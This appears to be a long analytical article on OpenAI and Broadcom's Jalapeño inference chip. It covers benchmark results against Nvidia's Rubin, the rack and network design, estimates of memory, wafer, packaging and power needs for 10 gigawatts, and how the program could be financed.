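Newer public results come mainly from Nvidia. It has run AgentX on Rubin with DeepSeek V4 Pro and reports up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user, a figure it published before SemiAnalysis had reviewed it. The multiple is probably so large because GB300 was close to its speed limit on this model, much as in OpenAI's 104-fold comparison. The result shows that Rubin can already run long agent sessions on a large recent model, which OpenAI has yet to demonstrate publicly for Jalapeño.

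Nvidia also reported results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that requires a minimum accuracy. On DeepSeek R1, 72 Rubin GPUs processed 1,183,327 tokens per second and 288 GB300s processed 2,705,130. Rubin was 1.75 times as fast per GPU, but its power rating is also higher, so the gain per rated watt was only 7 to 36 percent, depending on Rubin's power setting. Jalapeño's gain over GB300 on the same model in InferenceX was 67 percent. The two benchmarks use different requests, so this is weak evidence that Jalapeño could also remain competitive with Rubin per watt in high-volume work.

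On 16 November, NVIDIA announced on its *Groq 3 LPX* page that Rubin led in agentic inference on another benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints. By late November, SemiAnalysis listed both Jalapeño and Vera Rubin among the chips in InferenceX. OpenAI does not appear to have published an AgentX result or any measurements from the B0 stepping, so the August tests on A0 samples remain the main public evidence of Jalapeño's performance.

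## From one rack to ten gigawatts

OpenAI installs Jalapeño in pairs of racks. Each pair holds 128 accelerators and draws about 160 kilowatts. If the 10 gigawatts covers only the equipment in the racks, it would power 62,500 pairs with 8 million accelerators. OpenAI and Broadcom have not published a chip count, so this figure and everything calculated from it are estimates.

### The pair of racks

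One rack holds the accelerators, and the other holds the host computers, which load programs onto the chips and pass requests to them. According to Shan and colleagues, the accelerator rack has 16 trays of eight Jalapeño chips, plus eight trays of network switches. The host rack also has 16 trays, each with two AMD server processors and 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. Eight cables run from each host tray to the accelerator tray beside it, presumably one per chip.

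The accelerator rack draws 130 kilowatts and the host rack 31. The 128 accelerators, at 700 watts each, use 90 kilowatts of the accelerator rack's power. The other 40 go to switches, optical parts, power conversion and similar overheads. Across both racks, the total comes to about 1.25 kilowatts per accelerator, almost 80 percent more than the accelerator's own rating.

Operators also have to reserve more power than the racks normally use. Shan and colleagues report that the host rack has 50 kilowatts reserved, which brings the total reserved for the pair to 180 kilowatts.

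### A network in two levels

Within a rack, copper cables connect every accelerator to six Broadcom Tomahawk 6 switch chips, so any accelerator can reach any other through a single switch. Each accelerator can send 4.8 terabits (600 gigabytes) a second over this local network and receive as much at the same time. Together, the 128 accelerators can send 614.4 terabits a second, which equals the combined capacity of the six switches at 102.4 terabits a second each. The local network therefore has no bottleneck when all the accelerators send at full speed, but its switches have no spare ports.

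Shan and colleagues write that the chip's 32 network lanes run at 800 gigabits a second, which conflicts with their own totals. The local network uses 24 of the lanes, which would carry 19.2 terabits a second at that speed, four times the reported 4.8 terabits. The reported total implies 200 gigabits a second per lane. OpenAI's engineers confirmed 200-gigabit links in a Q&A at Hot Chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The 800 figure may be the combined speed of the four lanes that connect one chip to one switch.

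The remaining eight lanes connect each accelerator to a second, global network at 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) a second. This network joins up to 16 racks, or 2,048 accelerators. Two of the rack's switch trays serve it, and Shan and colleagues think each contains two Tomahawk 6 chips. Four of these chips would have exactly the capacity needed, because the rack's accelerators send 204.8 terabits a second to the trays, which must pass the same amount on to other racks, for a total of 409.6 terabits a second.

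Signals leave the rack as light. Shan and colleagues believe the signals pass through optical circuit switches, which redirect a beam from one fiber to another without reading the data. An operator could use the switches to change which racks belong to a group, for example to replace a failed one. Failures would be routine at this scale. If 1 percent of accelerators failed each year, a group of 2,048 would lose one about every 18 days.

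OpenAI calls the design a "half-flattened" two-level Clos network, according to ServeTheHome. A Clos network connects levels of small switches so that they work like one large switch. Normally a chip connects only to the first level, which passes traffic for distant chips to the second. Jalapeño has direct links to both levels, which is probably what "half-flattened" means. Traffic for another rack then skips one switch and doesn't compete with traffic inside the rack.

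The two levels have different speeds because there are two main ways to split a model. In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold part of the same matrix and must combine their results several times in every layer, which requires the fast local links. In expert parallelism, each chip holds different experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and a token's data travels only to the chips with the experts it uses. OpenAI intends the slower global links for this traffic.

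DeepSeek R1 illustrates how much data expert parallelism moves. The model sends each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers, as a list of 7,168 numbers. At one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, that is about 10 megabytes per token. At the peak rate of 13,700 tokens a second that each Jalapeño chip reached on this model, every chip would send about 137 gigabytes a second. This traffic would take up less than a quarter of the local bandwidth but more than two thirds of the global bandwidth, so keeping the experts within one rack is clearly better for a model of this size.

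The global network is mainly for larger models and longer conversations. Shan and colleagues put all scale-up networking at about 10 percent of the system's cost, so it is relatively cheap to include. They mention future models with 10 trillion to 20 trillion weights and conversations of 2 million to 4 million tokens. The weights alone would fit in one rack, since 20 trillion of them at 4 bits take up 10 terabytes and a rack has 30 terabytes of HBM. Serving many long conversations takes much more memory. With a KV cache as compact as DeepSeek R1's, a conversation of 4 million tokens would take up 280 gigabytes, more than the memory of one accelerator. One rack would have room for about 70 such conversations alongside the weights, while 16 racks sharing one copy of the model could hold more than 1,600.

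### Why Ethernet

The October 2025 agreement reserves the networking in these racks for Broadcom. Shan and colleagues estimate that each accelerator rack contains ten Tomahawk 6 chips, so 10 gigawatts of racks would need 625,000. Broadcom also makes the circuits that drive the links, and its Tomahawk switches can carry traffic both within and between racks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Using one family of switches for both simplifies spare parts, software and technician training.

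Broadcom's Charlie Kawwas said in OpenAI's press release that standards-based Ethernet gives the best combination of cost and performance. He sells Ethernet equipment, but there are other good reasons to use it. Several companies make compatible Ethernet switches, so OpenAI could in principle use another supplier for a later generation. According to Converge Digest, OpenAI has also trained several of its leading models over Ethernet with MRC, a protocol that spreads data over many paths and routes around a failed link within microseconds. The companies have not said whether Jalapeño uses MRC, but OpenAI's engineers at least know how to run Ethernet in very large clusters.

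The main alternative is NVLink, Nvidia's own scale-up network, which is faster per chip. Counting both directions, a Rubin GPU has 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware, while Jalapeño's local network provides 1.2 terabytes a second. Rubin also uses much more power, so the two have about the same bandwidth per rated watt. NVLink switches can do some arithmetic on the data passing through them, which speeds up the steps in which chips combine results. Nvidia's standard Rubin rack connects 72 GPUs through NVLink, compared with 128 accelerators in a Jalapeño rack and 2,048 in a full group.

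Nvidia has offered NVLink to makers of custom chips since 2025, so OpenAI could probably have used it. But OpenAI would then have relied on Nvidia for a central part of a system meant partly to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. AMD and other companies support a third option, an open standard called UALink, but it is newer than Ethernet and much less equipment is available for it.

Ethernet's traditional weakness is delay, because its designers had to handle every kind of traffic, including messages that arrive out of order or get lost. For a single user, delay matters more than bandwidth. If the chips must exchange results twice in each of DeepSeek R1's 61 layers, and each exchange takes one microsecond longer than on another network, that adds 0.12 milliseconds to every token, or about 9 percent of the 1.43 milliseconds that OpenAI measured. Jalapeño's record speeds show that its Ethernet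 network is fast enough to compete, but OpenAI has not published the network's delay separately.

### How many chips are in a gigawatt

At 160 kilowatts per pair of racks, one gigawatt works out to 6,250 pairs, or 800,000 accelerators. The 100 megawatts that Shan and colleagues describe as OpenAI's next goal would be about 80,000 accelerators. The total for 10 gigawatts depends heavily on what the companies included in that figure, which they have not explained.

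| What the 10 gigawatts covers | Power per accelerator | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| The chips alone, at their rated 700 watts | 0.70 kW | 14.3 million |
| Both racks, at the 160 kW they draw | 1.25 kW | 8.0 million |
| Both racks, at the 180 kW operators reserve | 1.41 kW | 7.1 million |
| The whole site, with 20 percent added for cooling and losses | 1.50 kW | 6.7 million |

The last row assumes that a site uses 1.2 watts for every watt that reaches the racks. Sites with efficient liquid cooling can use less, and older sites often use more.

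The middle rows are the most plausible. OpenAI and Broadcom announced 10 gigawatts of accelerators but described the deployment in terms of racks, and an operator can't use an accelerator without the equipment around it. The count could be higher, because the chips drew no more than 550 watts each in OpenAI's tests. If the 130-kilowatt figure for the accelerator rack assumes the full 700 watts per chip, a pair of racks could actually draw about 140 kilowatts, and 10 gigawatts would power 9.1 million accelerators. Operators could install that many only if they capped each chip's power.

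All these counts assume that every chip is a Jalapeño, although later generations will probably make up much of the total. Accelerators have generally become larger and used more power with each generation, as designers put more dies and memory into one package. If Jalapeños used 3 gigawatts and the other 7 went to successors that need 2.5 kilowatts each, including their share of the racks' power, the total would be 2.4 million Jalapeños and 2.8 million successors, or 5.2 million chips instead of 8 million.

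Demand for silicon and memory would fall much less than the number of packages, because a package that draws twice the power would probably contain about twice as much silicon and perhaps twice the memory. The estimates below therefore treat the whole program as 8 million Jalapeños, though a successor with a different balance of memory and arithmetic would change them.

### What 8 million chips require

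The next table shows the main requirements for one pair of racks, one gigawatt and the whole program.

| | One pair of racks | 1 gigawatt | 10 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 128 | 800,000 | 8 million |
| HBM4 stacks | 768 | 4.8 million | 48 million |
| HBM4 capacity | 30 terabytes | 0.19 exabytes | 1.9 exabytes |
| Ordinary memory in the hosts | 24 terabytes | 0.15 exabytes | 1.5 exabytes |
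| 3-nanometer wafers for compute dies | 2.6 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 6.5 | 41,000 | 410,000 |
| Electricity per year at full load | 1.4 gigawatt-hours | 8.8 terawatt-hours | 88 terawatt-hours |

An exabyte is a billion gigabytes. The memory figures follow directly from the specifications, but the wafer figures need some further assumptions.

A factory makes many dies on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. About 60 dies of 840 square millimeters fit on each wafer, since the round edge wastes some of the area. The table is based on an assumed 50 usable dies per wafer, because Jalapeño can work with some defects. If OpenAI could use only flawless dies, and 43 percent of all dies were flawless, the program would need 310,000 wafers.

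The compute die, the HBM stacks and the small connection die are then placed side by side on a base layer with very fine wiring. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. TSMC also makes the base layers on wafers, and each is much larger than the compute die. If each HBM stack takes about 140 square millimeters, and the connection die and gaps take some more, a Jalapeño package needs around 2,000 square millimeters of base layer, so about 20 fit on a wafer. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that more than 98 percent of packages are good, so losses at this stage are small.

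### Memory

HBM takes far more manufacturing capacity than its size suggests. A 36-gigabyte stack like Jalapeño's normally contains 12 memory dies, so 8 million accelerators need 576 million dies. If each wafer yields 300 good dies, that is 1.9 million memory wafers, about 12 times as many as the compute dies need. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports an estimate from the market researcher TrendForce that HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same capacity. At that ratio, the wafers for OpenAI's 1.9 exabytes could instead make about 6 to 7 exabytes of ordinary memory, enough for at least 700 million phones with 8 gigabytes each.

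HBM makers do not generally publish their output in gigabytes, so it is hard to calculate OpenAI's share. TrendForce expects HBM4 to make up 51 percent of HBM shipments in 2027, so about half will still be older types that Jalapeño does not use. It also expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, with HBM4 between $3 and $5.50. At those HBM4 prices, the memory in one Jalapeño would cost roughly $5,000 to $10,000.

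SK hynix, one of the three large makers, has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) adds that customers have asked for more than twice as much HBM as the company can ship. Such requests usually exaggerate a shortage, because buyers who expect only part of an order ask for more than they need. SK hynix also benefits when customers fear running out. But the signed agreements and the expected price rise point to a real shortage. If it lasts through 2030, as SK hynix expects, it will continue throughout OpenAI's program.

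Jalapeño is more exposed to this shortage than Nvidia's chips. It has 330 gigabytes of HBM per kilowatt of rated chip power, while Rubin has 125 to 160, so Jalapeños need more than twice as much HBM as Rubins for the same amount of power. Jalapeño also runs its memory slightly faster than Rubin. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia cut Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13 percent so that more of the available HBM4 would qualify. OpenAI needs stacks that pass a stricter test, and memory makers may have fewer of them.

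OpenAI could follow Nvidia and accept slower memory. This would barely affect a single user but would reduce throughput when many users share the chip. A lower speed would also make more of the memory stacks usable, but it would not increase the number that factories can produce.

The host computers also compete for memory. Their 1.5 exabytes of ordinary memory come from the same few companies, which have moved much of their production to HBM.

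### Wafers and packaging

TSMC's capacity for 3-nanometer chips should reach about 180,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market researcher IDC, earlier estimated 165,000. At either rate, all the compute dies for 10 gigawatts would take about one month of production. The 5 gigawatts that Broadcom expects OpenAI to install in 2028 would require 80,000 wafers, or less than 4 percent of TSMC's annual 3-nanometer capacity at the end-of-2026 rate.

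Even a small share of TSMC's capacity can be hard to get when its factories are full. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박's *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (2026). The company is adding 3-nanometer factories, although it normally stops expanding a process once it reaches its planned output. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, *台积电法说会* (2026), a factory in Tainan is to begin production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. A second in Tainan and one in Japan are to follow in 2028. Much of this capacity should arrive in time for the largest part of OpenAI's program.

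Packaging capacity has grown even faster. TSMC's CoWoS capacity was a little over 30,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025, and it should pass 130,000 by the end of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). The target for 2027 is about 200,000. Some in the industry hope for as many as 260,000 by the end of 2027, while AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives that figure for 2028. At 200,000 wafers a month, the 10-gigawatt program would take two months of TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity. Supplying 5 gigawatts in one year would take 8 or 9 percent of that year's capacity, about twice OpenAI's share of the 3-nanometer wafers.

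Forecasts are more hopeful for packaging than for memory. In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relayed investors' expectation that the shortfall would halve by the end of the year and shrink further in 2027. Other packaging companies are adding capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. The shortfall may shrink more slowly, though, because Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that in late October TSMC was considering raising prices by up to 20 percent. New packaging machines take about eight months to arrive, which is much faster than building a memory factory.

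Jalapeño's package should also be fairly easy to make. Its area is about 2.3 times the most a factory can print in one step, and TSMC already mass-produces packages at five times that limit.

### Electricity

A 10-gigawatt load running continuously for a year would use 88 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency estimates that all the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so OpenAI's program would use 18 percent as much. If the 10 gigawatts excludes cooling and losses, and these add 20 percent, the total rises to 105 terawatt-hours.

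Actual use will almost certainly be lower, partly because fewer people send requests at night. At an average load of 70 percent, the 10 gigawatts would use 61 terawatt-hours a year, about 13 percent of the 2025 total. The grid connection still has to cover peak load, so a lower average reduces the electricity bill but doesn't make sites easier to find.

### Which limit comes first

HBM4 is the manufactured part most likely to hold the program back. The HBM4 shortage appears larger than the packaging shortage, HBM4 makers expect it to last longer, and Jalapeño needs an unusually large amount of the memory. Packaging is probably the next most likely constraint. The 3-nanometer wafers should be the easiest of the three to secure, despite TSMC's warning about 2027, because OpenAI needs so few of them.

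Memory makers had settled most of their 2027 allocations by August 2026, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). The 1.3 gigawatts that Broadcom expects to deliver in 2027 would need about a quarter of an exabyte of HBM4. OpenAI and Broadcom have probably reserved most of it by now, because so much would be very hard to find late in the year. The risk is larger for 2028, when they would need almost four times as much. Tan says Broadcom has secured its supply for that year too, but he did not say how much of the memory is for OpenAI.

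If the parts arrive, the next limit is data center power, which Shan and colleagues say OpenAI already lacks. A power shortage would leave OpenAI with expensive chips it could not use, whereas a shortage of HBM4 would delay their delivery. TSMC is more optimistic about its customers as a whole. It sent teams to inspect power supplies and construction at US data centers, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the large cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC wants to sell chips, but it would also suffer if it built factories for customers who could not power those chips, so its inspections are reasonable evidence about the industry. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI, which has grown unusually fast and relies on partners for many of its sites.

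## Who pays for the chips

OpenAI loses money and cannot buy 10 gigawatts of chips from its own income. It will probably lease most of them from companies that borrow to buy them, with Broadcom promising to cover part of the lenders' losses if OpenAI stops paying rent. Broadcom arranged two financings of this kind in 2026, for $35 billion and $63 billion, but both were for Anthropic. In October Bloomberg reported early talks about a loan of around $30 billion for OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor Broadcom had announced a completed loan by early December, and most public information about OpenAI's financing comes from unnamed sources.

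### The first phase and Microsoft's share

According to AI Fire's *OpenAI’s Secret $18B 'Jalapeno' Gamble*, a newsletter from about May 2026, OpenAI needed $18 billion for a first phase of 1.3 gigawatts. Broadcom would finance it only if Microsoft bought 40 percent of the chips. Microsoft, OpenAI's long-time cloud provider and one of its largest shareholders, had not agreed. AI Fire does not name the outlet that first reported these terms, and the companies have not confirmed them.

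Microsoft's share, roughly half a gigawatt, would have cost about $7.2 billion. Broadcom would have had a customer with much stronger finances than OpenAI for a large part of the order. But Microsoft reportedly wanted data centers that could run any hardware, while OpenAI wanted sites built only for Jalapeño. A data center designed around one chip is a risky investment because the chip may perform poorly.

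It is not clear what Microsoft did next. On 3 June Tan told analysts about the contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027. The reported first phase was the same size, so the companies had probably settled the dispute in some form by then. Later that month he named Microsoft as a partner in the first deployment. The summary of The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* says Microsoft is "expected to buy 40 percent of the chips", but the article itself says only that Broadcom had reportedly demanded this. Microsoft may have agreed to buy the chips, or only to house chips that another company owns, which would be a much smaller commitment.

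### Broadcom's financing platform

On 9 June 2026 Broadcom launched the AI XPV Platform with Apollo and Blackstone, two large US investment firms. Apollo (2026) describes it as a way to fund more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for AI companies "including Anthropic and OpenAI", all of it using Broadcom's accelerators and networking. The first $35 billion went to just over a gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic.

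The platform's planned 20 gigawatts closely matches what Broadcom plans to sell to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2027 and 2028. Broadcom expects to supply Anthropic with 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028, according to 龙 in *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资，AI算力扩张加速转向杠杆化*. OpenAI's 6.3 gigawatts for the same two years brings the total to 21.3. Broadcom therefore seems to expect outside lenders to fund nearly all the capacity it supplies to these two customers. However, the 20 gigawatts is a design target, and the investors have not promised the roughly $280 billion it would cost at the reported price of OpenAI's first phase.

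### The reports of August and October

On 20 August Bloomberg reported that Broadcom wanted to raise more than $60 billion for Anthropic and unnamed "other companies". Dina (2026), in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*, says Apollo and Blackstone were again in the talks. Deutscher (2026), in *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing*, splits the higher figure into $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt, which the borrower repays first, and perhaps another $30 billion of junior debt. A day later CNBC reported $70 billion to $80 billion, according to Insider Monkey's *Broadcom (AVGO) Nears $70B Debt Financing Deal, Sources Say* (2026). Deutscher speculated that the other companies "may include" OpenAI.

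The final deal was smaller, and Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), published on 26 October, names only Anthropic as the customer. It says the money will buy accelerators and networking equipment for delivery from 2027. The August figures are therefore not evidence that anyone had agreed to lend money for OpenAI's chips.

Bloomberg reported the talks about OpenAI on 8 October. According to 龙's Chinese summary of the report, Broadcom had held preliminary discussions about raising around $30 billion but hadn't started a formal process, and the plan could still change. Broadcom, OpenAI and Blackstone declined to comment. A figure of more than $50 billion for OpenAI's chips also circulated in October.

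The talks may still lead to a deal, although none has been announced since then. Anthropic's $63 billion deal took a little over two months from Bloomberg's first report to the announcement, and by early December slightly less time than that had passed since the report about OpenAI.

### How the loans work

OpenAI's terms are not public, but they would probably resemble those of Anthropic's $35 billion deal. The research group Epoch AI describes that deal in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic first committed to lease the racks for five years. A special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction, then borrows from investors to buy the racks and leases them to Anthropic. It uses Anthropic's rent to pay interest and repay the loans, and if the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

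Atlas SP Partners, an Apollo business, set up the vehicle, according to Quartz (2026). The vehicle also raised some equity, which is money from its owners that normally absorbs losses before any lender does. Other investors took about half of the debt.

This structure lets Anthropic avoid raising $35 billion at the start without making Broadcom wait five years for its money. The lenders also release their funds in about 16 stages, as racks arrive. If OpenAI's loan worked the same way, a delay to the chips would also delay the borrowing, so lenders would not have paid for hardware that did not exist.

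The vehicle issued three kinds of notes, which are tradable loans:

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom covers losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75 percent | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5 percent | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the holders of the A notes, and Broadcom pays whatever they are still owed. Bloomberg and Quartz describe this promise as covering the full balance, while Epoch AI cites a reported limit of $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of A notes. Holders of the B notes get only what remains after the A notes are repaid.

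The companies call Broadcom's promise "residual value support". Bloomberg compares it with the financing of Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana for which Meta gave lenders similar protection. Meta was supporting a site for its own use. In the Anthropic deal, Broadcom provides the support as the seller of the equipment, because lenders have less confidence in its customer than in Meta.

The $63 billion deal also uses a special purpose vehicle, and Broadcom again supports an amount equal to the senior debt. 杨 notes in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底* that the parties did not disclose how much of the debt is senior. Bloomberg earlier reported a plan for $42 billion of senior and $18 billion of junior debt, with Blackstone's funds committing $9 billion of the junior debt.

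### Who loses if OpenAI cannot pay

Suppose OpenAI stops paying when its vehicle still owes $17 billion of senior and $3 billion of junior debt. If the racks sell for $18 billion, the senior lenders get all their money back, the junior lenders lose $2 billion and Broadcom pays nothing. If the racks sell for $8 billion, the junior lenders lose everything and Broadcom pays the senior lenders the missing $9 billion. In both cases the vehicle's owners lose their equity.

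The lower price is realistic for Jalapeño. Google and several other companies already run TPUs, so they might want Anthropic's, but only OpenAI has the software to run its models on Jalapeño at full speed. A buyer might also need OpenAI's permission to use its designs and code, unless the lenders secured those rights in advance. Broadcom is therefore taking more risk per dollar with OpenAI than with Anthropic. Broadcom's reported demand that Microsoft buy 40 percent also makes sense given that risk, since Microsoft would then have both the data centers and a motive to take over OpenAI's share.

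If the chips become outdated faster than expected, OpenAI bears the loss as long as it can pay. It would owe five years of rent on hardware that produces fewer tokens per dollar than its competitors' newer chips. Lenders and Broadcom lose only if OpenAI also defaults, but a default could easily coincide with a drop in the chips' value. A fall in demand for AI would reduce both OpenAI's income and the resale price of its chips. A much better chip from Nvidia could do the same if OpenAI's competitors used it to cut their prices.

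Broadcom already supports up to about $30 billion of debt in the first Anthropic deal and, if the reported split is right, at least $42 billion in the second. A $30 billion loan for OpenAI with a similar structure would add $21 billion to $26 billion, bringing Broadcom's total exposure to nearly $100 billion, about as much as it expects to earn from AI chips in 2027. Broadcom would not lose the whole amount even if both customers failed, because the racks would still be worth something and the debt shrinks as the customers pay rent. But it would have to make the debt payments while orders for new chips were collapsing.

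### What a gigawatt costs

OpenAI's first phase reportedly costs $18 billion for 1.3 gigawatts, or about $14 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, all ten gigawatts would cost roughly $140 billion. Broadcom's statements about its AI business imply $12 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, so the reported price is plausible as the part of the total cost that goes to Broadcom.

The $18 billion figure is probably too low for complete racks. A gigawatt of racks contains about 800,000 Jalapeños, so the price works out to about $17,300 per chip, including network equipment. Memory may account for $5,000 to $10,000 of that in 2027. The price rise that TrendForce expects that year would add about $3,500 per Jalapeño, or $3.6 billion for the first phase. The $18 billion figure dates from the spring and may not include this increase. It may also leave out host computers and rack assembly, because Tan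 said in June that Broadcom sells only chips. It almost certainly excludes interest, buildings and electricity.

Anthropic's hardware seems to cost much more than OpenAI's $14 billion per gigawatt. The financing vehicle borrowed $34.5 billion for "more than 1 GW" of TPU systems, and the five data centers intended for them have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The debt is about $24 billion per gigawatt if the TPUs use all of that capacity, and almost $35 billion if they use only one gigawatt. The full price is higher because the vehicle also used equity. The difference may be partly because Anthropic is leasing complete systems, and Google, which designed the TPU, may earn a margin on them.

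Epoch AI's figures also give a minimum cost for the buildings. The developers of the five sites borrowed $15.2 billion, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt, and added their own money. For comparison, Nvidia's Huang told analysts in August 2025 that a complete one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia receives about $35 billion.

| | Per gigawatt | Ten gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
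| OpenAI's chips, at the reported first-phase price | $14 billion | $138 billion |
| Anthropic's TPU systems, debt only | $24–35 billion | $240–345 billion |
| Buildings for Anthropic, debt only | $11 billion | $106 billion |
| OpenAI's chips plus buildings | $24 billion | $245 billion |
| Anthropic's TPU systems plus buildings | $35–45 billion | $350–450 billion |
| Complete Nvidia data center, Huang's estimate | $50–60 billion | $500–600 billion |

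$245 billion is therefore close to a minimum for OpenAI's whole program, and $350 billion or more is quite possible. If Jalapeño cost less than half as much per gigawatt as the alternatives, it should produce far more tokens per dollar than Rubin, not about the same number. This is another reason to think $14 billion does not cover everything in the racks.

The reported loans are also consistent with a higher price. At $14 billion per gigawatt, $30 billion would buy 2.2 gigawatts, more than the 1.3 gigawatts OpenAI has committed to for 2027. If the loan covers only those 1.3 gigawatts, the price has risen to $23 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the low estimate for Anthropic. A loan of more than $50 billion would mean at least $38 billion per gigawatt for the same chips, so it would more likely also cover some of the 2028 deliveries.

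### OpenAI's income and the rent

TNW reported in November that OpenAI had about $10 billion of revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar it took in. Companies often leave stock-based pay and some other costs out of adjusted results, so the full loss was probably larger. AI Fire mentions an unattributed projection that OpenAI will burn more than $200 billion of cash through 2029.

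The lease depends on OpenAI's future income, which is hard to predict from its recent figures. *The AI race may be decided by financing* (Brady, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. That was about $20 billion less than the figure investors had heard a month earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported in early December that annualized revenue had hardly changed in the two months since September, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The growth is clear over a longer period, as Epoch AI puts annualized revenue in February at just over $25 billion.

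OpenAI could probably afford enough rent to cover the payments on one $30 billion loan. Repaying it over five years at 6 percent, roughly the average rate in Anthropic's first deal, would take $7.1 billion a year. That is about $1.8 billion a quarter, or 18 percent of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. Some of the rent would replace what OpenAI now pays for other computing capacity, so its total costs would rise by less than that.

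The whole program is much harder to pay for. At the reported price, each gigawatt of chips would cost about $3.3 billion a year over five years. A building loan of $10.6 billion at 7.75 percent, the rate at one of Anthropic's sites, adds $1.6 billion a year if repaid over ten years. Electricity adds $0.5 billion at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. The total is about $5.4 billion a year per gigawatt, or $54 billion for all ten. That exceeds OpenAI's annualized revenue, and it doesn't include training, staff or other chips. At the upper estimate for Anthropic's hardware, the annual cost would be almost twice as high.

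OpenAI does not have to pay the $54 billion yet. If its revenue doubled twice by the end of 2029, to $200 billion a year, that amount would be a manageable share. If revenue stayed near $50 billion, OpenAI would have to stop ordering chips long before it reached 10 gigawatts. The contracts known so far would probably allow that, since Tan has mentioned a commitment only for the first 1.3 gigawatts.

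### Does the financing inflate demand?

Critics of vendor financing argue that a company can create demand for its own products by helping customers who could not otherwise afford them. In the late 1990s, the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent large sums to new telephone companies, which spent the money on the lenders' equipment. Sales looked strong until many customers went bankrupt, and the manufacturers lost the loans and the future orders. On this view, some of the gigawatts in Broadcom's forecasts are there because lenders trust Broadcom, rather than because people will pay for that much computing.

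Brady also questions whether customers in such deals pay the right price and can shop around. Broadcom offers its support only for systems with its hardware, so OpenAI would have to find another guarantor or pay more to borrow if it switched chip partners. Other chip companies also use their finances to win customers. Nvidia has recruited six finance firms to raise more than $500 billion for its customers' infrastructure, and AMD has offered its shares to OpenAI and Meta at a penny each.

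Brady also notes that General Motors and General Electric financed their customers for decades, so the practice alone does not show that demand is not real. It becomes dangerous when investors cannot see the risk. GE reported its finance arm as a single line in its accounts even when the arm produced almost half of the company's earnings, and the 2008 financial crisis exposed how vulnerable it was. Broadcom has at least announced its two Anthropic deals, although it left out the size of its promise in the second.

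The interest that Broadcom's support saves a customer is one measure of how much the support affects demand. In Anthropic's first deal, the A2 notes paid 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the value of the support, since part of it reflects that A2 holders are repaid first. If the gap applied to all $30 billion of A notes, Anthropic would save at most about $2.6 billion over the five years it takes to repay them, or 7 percent of the total amount borrowed. That saving alone would hardly explain a $35 billion order, but the estimate assumes that lenders would have provided the $30 billion at 8.5 percent without Broadcom's support. They may have been willing to lend only a fraction of it on those terms, in which case the support made most of the purchase possible.

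Supporters reply that the hardware pays for itself by making inference cheaper. Apollo says the platform's systems will significantly lower the cost of each token, and AI Fire calls Jalapeño OpenAI's best chance of becoming profitable. The argument works well where Jalapeños replace computing that OpenAI would otherwise rent at a higher price. If Tan is right that they halve the cost of running a model, each gigawatt costs $14 billion and saves OpenAI about the same amount. If Jalapeño only matches Rubin's cost per token, as Shan and colleagues estimate, OpenAI saves little by choosing it.

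Most of the 10 gigawatts cannot be replacement capacity, however, because the annual cost exceeds OpenAI's current revenue. The additional chips will earn back their cost only if customers buy far more tokens than they do now. Cheaper tokens encourage that, but competition may force OpenAI to pass the savings on to customers, leaving it less money for the rent.

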